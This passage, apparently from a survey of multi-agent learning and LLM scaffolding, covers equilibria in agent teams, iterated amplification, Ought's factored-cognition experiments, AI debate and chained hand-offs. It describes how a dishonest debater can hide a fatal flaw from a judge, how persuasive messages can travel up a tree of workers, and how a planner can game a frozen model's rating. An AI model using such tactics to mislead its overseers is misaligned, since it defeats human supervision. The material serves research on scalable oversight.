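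The method can also work where the theory doesn't apply. In the bidding game Bluff, remembering just the last eight bids cut memory use by 85 percent and raised regret only slightly. The forgetful climbing game is far from well-formed, since column 1 is worth 11 after one row and −30 after another.

### Copies that learn one strategy

Developers often train several copies of an agent with the same parameters, so that every copy follows the same rule. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study this case in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They prove that if all the players have the same payoff, interchangeable players use the same strategy, and no small change to the shared strategy raises the payoff, then no single player can gain by switching to any other strategy.

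They assume, for contradiction, that the shared strategy is a local optimum but one player could gain by switching to an action a. If every copy shifts a small probability ε to a, the chance that exactly one copy's action changes is proportional to ε, while the chance that several change is at most proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from multiple ones, so the shared strategy was not a local optimum. Tewolde and colleagues used the same first-order reasoning to show that causal equilibria are the stationary points of the payoff.

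So once a shared strategy has reached a local optimum, training one copy alone can't improve the team. The result is stable but not necessarily good. In the A and B example, BB is a local optimum among shared strategies, so the theorem applies to it.

Two copies may also do better by changing in different ways. Emmons and colleagues give a version of the two-task problem in which two identical taxis should serve different groups of passengers. The best shared strategy is again a coin toss, but if either taxi favours one group even slightly, its partner does better by always serving the other. They prove that, apart from certain special cases with ties, a shared local optimum is stable against small joint changes of this kind only if it involves no randomness. In their experiments on games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy they found involved randomness in 36 to 60 percent of games,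 depending on the numbers of players and actions.

Sharing a strategy can also reduce the reward only slightly. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Robots that share a strategy can reach the second outcome only by randomising, which succeeds at most 39 percent of the time. They do better by all choosing a, and no small joint change to their strategies improves on that.

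The theorem also does not ensure that training finds the best shared strategy. Emmons and colleagues ran two learning methods ten times each on every game and compared each run with the best result from all twenty. Single runs equaled that result up to 93 percent of the time in small random games, but as little as 24 percent in larger games and in games that reward matching. The best of ten runs equaled it at least 87 percent of the time, so restarting from different random strategies is an easy partial remedy.

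### Regret matching against gradient methods

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (February 2026), Tewolde and colleagues compared learning methods on the 61 test problems. Some are test-and-deployment problems like the one described earlier. Others involve finding members of hidden groups in a network, where the agent forgets any candidate who is not a member, like a Battleship player who remembers hits but not misses. The rest are randomly generated trees.

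Tewolde and colleagues compared three gradient methods with four forms of regret matching and with Gurobi, the commercial solver that searches for the unified optimum. The gradient methods were ordinary gradient descent, a variant that uses a prediction of the next gradient, and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes. They didn't use counterfactual regret minimisation, because it is unclear what it means to play towards an information set that a player may visit several times. They updated the strategy at each information set using the actual effect of its actions on the payoff, as a sub-agent in the agent form would. The table shows five of the eight methods.

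| Method | Matched the best value any method found | Converged within the limits | Average speed rank out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36% | 28% | 8.0 |
| Gradient descent | 44% | 72% | 5.1 |
| AMSGrad | 61% | 98% | 3.4 |
| Regret matching | 70% | 84% | 2.8 |
| Regret matching+ | 70% | 90% | 2.7 |

Regret matching+ resets negative regret totals to zero after each round, so it can quickly return to an action that did poorly early on. The comparison gave the gradient methods an advantage, because Tewolde and colleagues reported the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad, while regret matching has nothing to tune. AMSGrad converged most often, but sometimes to a worse strategy. On one group-finding problem with 2.2 million nodes, it finished in 23 minutes with a value of 15.87, while regret matching took over two hours and reached 16.36.

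Regret matching therefore seems to be a better way to search for a causal equilibrium, but it can still reach a poor one. In the climbing game, starting from uniform choices, it moves to the outcome worth 5 in the second round and finishes at 7, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did. In the smaller examples that Tewolde and colleagues show, Gurobi finished and so established the optimum, and the other methods all reached it. On a random tree with 24,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy worth 0.72 before it ran out of time, while the other methods stopped at 0.66 to 0.68.

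Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which both families of methods fail. In one, the agent chooses a probability x and its payoff is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. With k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the payoff is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. But the payoff falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.89, so a learner that starts below that point, as about 89 percent of random starts do, moves toward 0 and ends up with the lower payoff.

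### Credit in teams of language models

When several language models work on a task together, the simplest way to train them is to give each one the team's reward. They then share a payoff, as in the agent form, but each model's reward also depends on what the others did. A model that found the right file may get a low reward because another model then deleted the file.

Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, build on a method that uses a shared critic, a model that sees every agent's history during training and estimates the team's future reward. After each turn, training makes the agents' outputs more or less likely according to

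advantage = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward on that turn, V is the critic's estimate before or after it, and γ is a discount factor. A turn that improves the team's prospects gets credit immediately, even if the reward comes much later. All the agents receive the same advantage, however, so the critic divides credit among turns and not among agents. Each agent's own contribution shows up only as an average over many runs in which the others act differently.

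Chen and colleagues list related methods, including MAGRPO, which trains agents on joint rewards without a critic, and Dr. MAS, which scales each agent's learning signal by that agent's own reward statistics to make training more stable.

A critic makes learning less noisy but doesn't remove bad equilibria. Chen and colleagues show that subtracting the critic's estimate, if it is made before the agents act, leaves the average update unchanged. Near BB, where each agent rarely chooses A, B remains the better reply, so both agents learn to choose A even less often, however accurate the critic is.

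Chen and colleagues' own method, BCMAAC, adds a small network that summarises what each agent knows. During training, the network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action, using answers taken from the completed run. After training, each agent acts on its own history and summary, without the critic. They tested BCMAAC on six two-agent tasks. The table shows answer-matching scores for the two search tasks and success rates for the other four. The middle column shows results for the shared critic without the summaries.

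| Task | One trained agent | Two agents, shared critic | Two agents, BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Combining several sources | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Editing a file system | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

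On the file-system task, one agent could only read and the other could only write, and the writer could use a path only if the reader had found it on an earlier turn. A single agent that did both jobs avoided this hand-off and beat the pair trained with the plain shared critic. The single agent also beat agents trained with that critic on the multilingual search task, where BCMAAC's lead over the single agent is well within the variation between runs.

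Splitting an untrained model into two agents that relied on prompts reduced the share of file-system tasks completed from 53.8 percent to 25.3 percent when the agents worked in parallel, and to 4.6 percent when they worked in sequence.

These results show that training can recover much of what a split loses, but they don't show that BCMAAC escapes bad equilibria. BCMAAC gives the agents a better record of past events and a more detailed training signal, and either could raise the score without changing which combinations are stable. When Chen and colleagues trained the summaries on only one kind of prediction, the results fell between the shared critic's and the full method's on every task. Predicting the partner's action helped more on the bridge-building task, while predicting facts about the task helped more on the others.

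### Training only the orchestrator

Developers can simplify the credit problem by training one part of the system and freezing the rest. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes AgentFlow, a system with a planner, a tool executor, a verifier and a solution generator. Most of these are fixed copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, and only the planner learns. Because the other parts do not change, training the planner is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any lasting improvement in the team's reward must come from changes in the planner.

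The drawback is that the planner can only learn a best reply to the parts it has. In the climbing game, a row learner would get at most 6 if its partner were frozen at column 3, and at most 7 if its partner were frozen at column 2. It could reach 11 only if the partner already chose column 1. Training the two in turn, with the other frozen each time, would raise the payoff from 5 to 6 and then to 7, but no further.

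A planner that gives instructions can change several sub-agents' actions at once, like the coordinator in team theory, because a sub-agent's actions can still change when its parameters are frozen. If the sub-agents follow instructions, the planner can tell one to choose row 1 and the other to choose column 1, so the move from 7 to 11 requires a change in only one learner's behaviour. This works only to the extent that the instructions can convey what each sub-agent needs to know.

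The planner's reward also affects which combination training reaches. Another system in the survey trains a search planner for a frozen model that writes the answers. The reward combines the final result with the frozen model's rating of the plan, minus a penalty for excessive planning. The rating gives the planner feedback before the answer is known, but the planner can increase its reward by writing plans that the frozen model rates highly, even if the answers don't improve.

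Some systems let the planner, or orchestrator, decide how many sub-agents to use. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task, gives them roles, models and tools, runs several at the same time, and combines their reports. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best-documented commercial example of training an orchestrator to do this. Moonshot used Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, in which creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the orchestrator can learn to take.

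Moonshot reports that K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that its successor K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure how much training the orchestrator improved the results. Measuring that would require comparing the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that uses the same sub-agents and amount of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* says that outsiders can't reproduce the K2.5 training from the published details, and treats the K2.6 figures only as evidence of how Moonshot deploys the system.

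## Factored cognition and trees of small questions

An orchestrator that divides a task among sub-agents assumes that they can do the parts separately and that someone can combine the results. The nonprofit Ought (2018) set out to test this assumption for difficult questions in a project called Factored Cognition. Each worker would handle a small piece of the thinking without knowing the overall problem. Part of the motivation was that people might be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do if large pieces of reasoning can be broken down into judgments that a person can check.

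### A person who can consult copies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised version in 2016. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose each copy asks two subquestions, and copies three levels below the original person answer without help. The tree then contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people. With a hundred levels, it would contain more than 10³⁰.

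Christiano hoped that HCH would capture what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. Each copy of the person makes a small judgment, but the whole tree can consider far more than one person could. He was unsure whether it would work. If the person is wary of strange answers from copies lower in the tree, the tree is more likely to reflect their interests but is also less capable.

### Iterated amplification

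Nobody can run HCH, but a model can learn to approximate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their method iterated amplification. It trains a model X with the help of a person H:

1. H receives a question, asks X several subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.
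3. The second model takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

All four steps run at the same time. X answers at random at first, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

One of the test tasks is to find where an item ends up after a set of 64 is shuffled a number of times by the same rule. To find its position after 16 shuffles, H asks X for its position after 8, and then asks where an item in that position goes after 8 more. X learns short sequences of shuffles first and longer ones later.

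X learned this task and four similar ones using between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiments don't show that people can divide real problems.

Christiano and colleagues think people often can, because the copies only have to help a little. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. The researchers accept that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. X may learn to treat the problem as a whole, but it still learns to reproduce the answers the divided process gave, including any mistakes.

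According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, it also requires that delegating to copies and training X on the results both preserve the person's goals. Given enough assistants, memory and time, at least some people must also be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

### Correct answers and a wrong decision

A tree can reach a bad decision even if every worker below the root answers correctly. Suppose a hospital can buy one power supply that fails in 3 percent of years, or two cheaper ones, either of which can run the building alone. The root worker asks one worker how often the first cheap supply fails and another how often the second does. Both correctly answer 10 percent of years. The root worker multiplies the two rates as if the failures were independent, concludes that both supplies will fail in only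 1 percent of years, and chooses the pair.

But both supplies are in the same basement, which floods in 8 percent of years. Floods cause most of the failures that the two workers counted, so both supplies fail together in just over 8 percent of years. Each worker saw where its supply was but left this out because the question asked only for a failure rate. No one was assigned to look for a connection between the supplies, but a unified reasoner with both files would have noticed it.

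Neither the root nor any one worker can fix this alone. Suppose the tree handles many such choices, and the two supplies share a location in one case out of twenty. If the root sees only failure rates, it should choose the pair, which fails on average in 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35 percent of years. If only one worker starts reporting locations, the root's rule ignores them. If only the root changes, it looks for shared locations in reports that don't give locations. If all three change, the root can buy the single supply whenever the pair shares a location, and the average failure rate falls to 1.1 percent. The original arrangement is therefore a person-by-person optimum, like BB.

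The root could also ask whether one event might stop both supplies, but it would have to think of the question, and whoever answered would need both files. With twenty subquestions, 190 pairs of answers might be connected in this way.

### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought tested an extreme division of work by having 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, make progress, and hand over to someone new. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

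That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many chains had no more time than a single programmer might have needed. Most players were also new to the format. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient. One participant made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to isolate, and in the longest chain, of 41 people, a one-line error was still in the code at the end.

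By 2019, Ought had switched from dividing up the work to dividing up its evaluation. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and that even moderately interesting tasks had required enormous trees. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each became a new contest with a different judge.

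These trees also became too large. One ran for over two months and involved 42 subquestions and 195 assignments without producing an answer at the root. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single branch, but had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) ran a further experiment with small trees of fixed size. An expert who had read a film review made a claim about it, which was true about half the time, and supported the claim with quotes or with subclaims backed by quotes. Another expert added quotes against each step. Each judge saw a single step, and the tree counted as valid only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

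| What judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotes | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 91% | 42% |

The 100 percent in the first row is based on only two accepted claims, and the 91 percent on eleven. Ought also chose the passing thresholds after seeing the results. With another plausible threshold for the largest trees, only 60 percent of accepted claims were true. The experiment shows that separate judges can catch some bad arguments, but it doesn't show that adding a level of subclaims helps.

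Lack of context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for that meaning was scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey it. Judges also did not notice that key evidence was missing in eight of the nine trees they wrongly accepted under one setting.

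Every step has to pass, so judges are more likely to reject a true claim when the tree is larger. Their occasional mistakes add up, as they did in the plan with twenty steps. Ought gave each step to several judges to reduce these errors, but the judges disagreed widely.

Ought also tried using GPT-2, a language model far weaker than current ones, to split questions into subquestions automatically. The system searched the web for answers to the subquestions and got about 30 percent of a set of compound questions right. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's steps matched people's steps 15 percent of the time.

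### Wentworth's case against problem factorisation

In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that everyday experience had already settled the matter. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Most people in real bureaucracies want to help, he said, but bureaucracies still perform badly because coordination is scarce and problems are hard to divide cleanly. He thought anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the relay results. He described the argument as deliberately one-sided and said his considered views were usually kinder.

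Wentworth's main evidence was work that requires two kinds of knowledge. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows contract law to produce a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He had seen the same with product designers who could program. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to find a way to divide such work well, and he sees no good general solution. Another commenter gave an example from engineering, where the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would not find.

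Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that economists explain most of the inefficiency of organisations by conflicts of interest, which copies of one person don't have. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty people who shared a goal still had plenty of coordination problems, because it is hard to know whose work is helping. A third participant described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating pandemic rules. They saved that time by putting a price on each person's risk of infection, so everyone could see what their plans would cost the others.

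The hospital example supports Wentworth on this point because the three workers share a goal and still choose badly. Dai's reply removes only one of the causes of failure.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, was optimistic for a different reason. A protocol developed for one copy works for every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each employee. A protocol can also change what many workers do at once. For example, the rule "always report where equipment is" would fix the hospital's tree. Wentworth accepted this advantage but thought researchers should test it on people first. Shah also argued that trees can grow far larger than any human organisation, but Wentworth was not persuaded, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

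Wentworth's other concern was that persuasive messages could spread up the tree whether or not they were true. Suppose a worker far down ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, each worker above may pass it on. In a tree with a million workers, a message that one worker in 100,000 would write appears about ten times, and the most persuasive version has the best chance of reaching the top. This can happen even if every worker is honest. Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he wasn't confident that this would be enough.

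### Arguments with one hidden flaw

In debate, another proposal for supervising AI, two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the debaters follow one path down the same kind of tree until they reach something the judge can check. Ideally, an honest debater always steers the debate towards the flaw in the other's argument, so one path is enough to test the whole tree.

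*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments with human debaters that cast doubt on this. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split both assertions again in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions with one error. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

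Prime numbers give another example. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way for a judge to tell these cases apart, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They conclude that debate can support only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong. Amplification has a similar weakness,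 since a tree may contain subquestions that X can't answer, and it may be impossible to tell that tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges at the last level.

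In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it doesn't. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and predicts that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover no longer benefits from hiding the error, because it can't locate the error either.

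The method can also reject correct arguments, because the estimator can assign a small probability of error to many subclaims at once. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because the errors might never coincide, in which case their probabilities add. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the majority decides, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result.

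Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds for a tree with d levels of division:

- If the argument is ρ-stable and some available prover can correctly answer every question in it, an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, for nearly all inputs.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is how often the prover's answer to the main question is correct and η is a small error.

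With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover can expect at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover whose answers are right half the time can average at most about 0.031 plus η, so training should favour correct answers. The second bound doesn't require stability. If only unstable arguments are available, the prover may fail to win with a correct answer, but it still can't gain by giving wrong ones.

The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows with 2³ᑫ/η², where q is the number of subclaims per step. For four subclaims, 2³ᑫ is 4,096, but for ten it is over a billion, so each step must have few subclaims. The error η must also be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so deep trees need a lot of computation.

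The bounds concern average payoffs, so they don't guarantee that the judge is right about every question. They also depend on the person's judgments at the last level being correct. In a July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. They suggest that mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can ruin the result, may need computer checking instead.

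The theorem also assumes that combining correct answers to the subclaims by the agreed rule gives the correct answer to the question above them. In the hospital's tree, multiplying the two failure rates breaks this assumption. An honest estimator could agree with both rates, and the debate would still end in favor of buying the pair.

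## Chains of agents that hand work on

A scaffold, the program around a language model, can also divide a task over time, as Ought's relay did with programmers. One call to the model works on the task for a while, writes a summary and stops. The next call starts from the task statement and the summary, continues the work and writes its own summary. Each call works from a text called its context, which holds its instructions, any tool results and its own earlier reasoning. A single agent keeps adding to one context, while a chain replaces most of that text at every hand-off and loses any earlier reasoning or tool results that the summary leaves out.

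### The data-processing argument

An ideal agent would gain nothing from such hand-offs. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context just before a hand-off, and M the message to the next agent. The sender computes M from C, perhaps with some randomness, and has no other access to Y. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

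Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also argue directly that the lowest error rate an agent can reach from C is never higher than the lowest it can reach from M. If a rule for answering from M is right 80 percent of the time, an agent that holds C can write M for itself, apply the same rule and be right just as often. It may also have better rules available.

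*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a more general result for any network of agents without loops, in which some agents may receive private signals such as tool results. A single decision maker that sees all the same signals and uses them optimally has an expected loss no higher than the network's. This result is in the first version of the paper, from March 2026. The current version has different results, about agents' reports.

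Ao and colleagues also measure the loss caused by each message. Suppose the last agent must give a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, Y. Replacing the full context C with the message M then raises the lowest expected loss by I(Y; C | M), the information about Y that C would add to M. For example, the full context might make "yes" 90 percent likely in half of all cases and 10 percent likely in the other half. If the message leaves out the evidence, the next agent's best option is to give "yes" a probability of 50 percent every time, and its expected loss rises from 0.325 to 0.693. These increases add up along a chain.

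A later agent in a chain can bring in new information, but a fair comparison then gives the single agent the same source. In a test with questions about invented entities, Ao and colleagues raised one agent's accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent by giving it a lookup tool. Anyone who compared a chain that had the tool with a single agent that lacked it would mistake the tool's benefit for a benefit of the chain.

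### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction in April 2026 on questions that require several facts in succession, using four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. They measured reasoning budgets in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The single agent could spend its whole budget in one call. In the chain, a planner divided the question into steps, successive workers shared the budget and passed messages forward, and a final call combined their results. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two question sets, with a debate between two agents for comparison.

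| Reasoning budget | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At every budget of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. Debate nearly caught up at the largest budgets, but the chain did not. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent used fewer tokens than the chain, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the chain.

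Lost messages explain only part of the gap. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a chain, and 72 the other way around. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, the chain never wrote the correct answer. Tran and Kiela attribute many of these failures to worker agents that explored widely and drifted from the question.

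Ao and colleagues found much larger losses in a relay with 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 percent correctly alone, but 41.2 percent in a relay of two agents, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The later agents never saw the question. In the three-agent relay, the first agent was also told to analyse the question without answering it. Passing on just the letter of the single agent's answer would have preserved its accuracy, so these figures show how much accuracy a badly chosen message can lose, but not that splitting the work makes such losses unavoidable.

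### Contexts that models use badly

The theorems assume an agent that uses everything in its context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". If a real agent uses only a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does at least as well as an agent that reads M. A good summary can then contain less information than the full context and still lead to better answers.

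Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the input of Qwen3-30B. The single agent still did better than the chain when they masked 30 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the chain did better at 70 percent. The chain did not outperform the single agent when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, so degrading the input does not always give the chain an advantage.

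Random corruption is also a poor stand-in for a context that fills up during a long task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did with short contexts. The paper also works out how long a task must be before this decline outweighs the drawbacks of hand-offs.

### The crossover depth

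Anchan and Sen consider a task that succeeds only if every one of its steps does, and assume that steps fail independently. Their model uses these quantities:

- L is the number of steps.
- c₀ is the length of the task statement in tokens, and k is the number of tokens each step adds. The single agent's context at step t therefore has c₀ + kt tokens.
- s is the length of the summary at a hand-off. If every agent does one step, each agent after the first works with c₀ + s + k tokens.
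- ε(c) is the probability that a step fails when the context has c tokens, and g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)) is the same risk on a logarithmic scale. Adding up g over all the steps gives minus the logarithm of the probability of success.
- λ is the amount by which g rises per extra token, if g is a straight line.
- h is the cost of one hand-off on the same scale. It covers only the harm from working with a summary that the length of the context doesn't explain.

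At step t, the single agent's context is k(t − 1) − s tokens longer than a fresh agent's, so its extra risk is λ times that difference. Over steps 2 to L, the average of t − 1 is L/2, which makes the average extra risk λ(kL/2 − s). The chain does better when this exceeds h, that is, when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an agent that checks a ledger. They use plausible values rather than measured ones, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. Then λs is 0.0015, λk is 0.002, and the crossover is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so a single agent does better up to 21 transactions and a chain does better from 22. With their other values (c₀ = 1,000 and a baseline risk of 0.002), a single agent completes 50 transactions without error 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the chain.

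Handing over after every step is still wasteful. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 here. With five steps per agent, the chain's success rate at 50 transactions rises to 41 percent.

If λ is zero, handing work off has no benefit and the single agent is never worse, which agrees with the data-processing argument. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether performance falls as the context grows, and the answer can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The rate of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5 to 6 percent, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5 percent.

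### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task itself on gpt-oss-20b. The model had to keep an exact running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and other transactions. Some entries released or reversed an earlier amount but gave only its identifier, so the model had to look up the amount in its context or in a note. The single agent worked in one growing conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions.

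The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 percent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with over 36,000. To measure the hand-off cost, Anchan and Sen had the model do the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note. It made fewer errors with the note. After allowing for the note's shorter context, they estimated a hand-off cost of h = 0.036, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with no cost.

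They predicted from these measurements a crossover at 10 steps, though resampling the data gave values from 6 to 27. They also predicted how often each system would get every step right. The predictions leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The table compares the predictions with results on 100 ledgers of each length and gives the share of ledgers with a correct final balance.

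| Steps | System | Predicted, all non-fee steps right | Observed | Final balance right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Single agent | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| 20 | Chain | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| 50 | Single agent | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | Chain | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| 100 | Single agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | Chain | 7% | 11% | 10% |

The chain outperformed the single agent at all three lengths, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the measured result. But the shortest ledgers had 20 steps, twice the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether the single agent does better on short tasks. Anchan and Sen tested one model on two tasks and chose their final method of analysis after completing the runs. They point out that a model that handles long contexts better would have a later crossover.

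The notes also suited the task unusually well. Reversals never reached back more than twelve transactions, so a note that followed the instructions contained everything the next agent needed. In most projects, whoever designs the notes doesn't know in advance which details will matter.

### Passing on the complete state

A hand-off does no harm if the message contains everything that matters for the rest of the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the general strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returned one move and the new position. As the number of disks grew,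 the error rate per step stayed about the same.

An error rate of one in a thousand would still produce about a thousand mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

If errors are independent and p = 0.999, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. In the actual run, some steps were harder than others, and one took 18 rounds, but the run finished without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confused reasoning.

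Voting can't restore a fact that the message left out, because every voter reads the same message. In Anchan and Sen's model, a chain of single steps succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), however good the voting is. Over a million steps, even h = 0.000001 limits the chance of success to about 37 percent. The puzzle avoids this loss because the next move depends only on the current position, which fits in a short list. Every prompt also included the strategy, so the run tested only whether a chain could carry out a plan it was given.

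### What summaries drop

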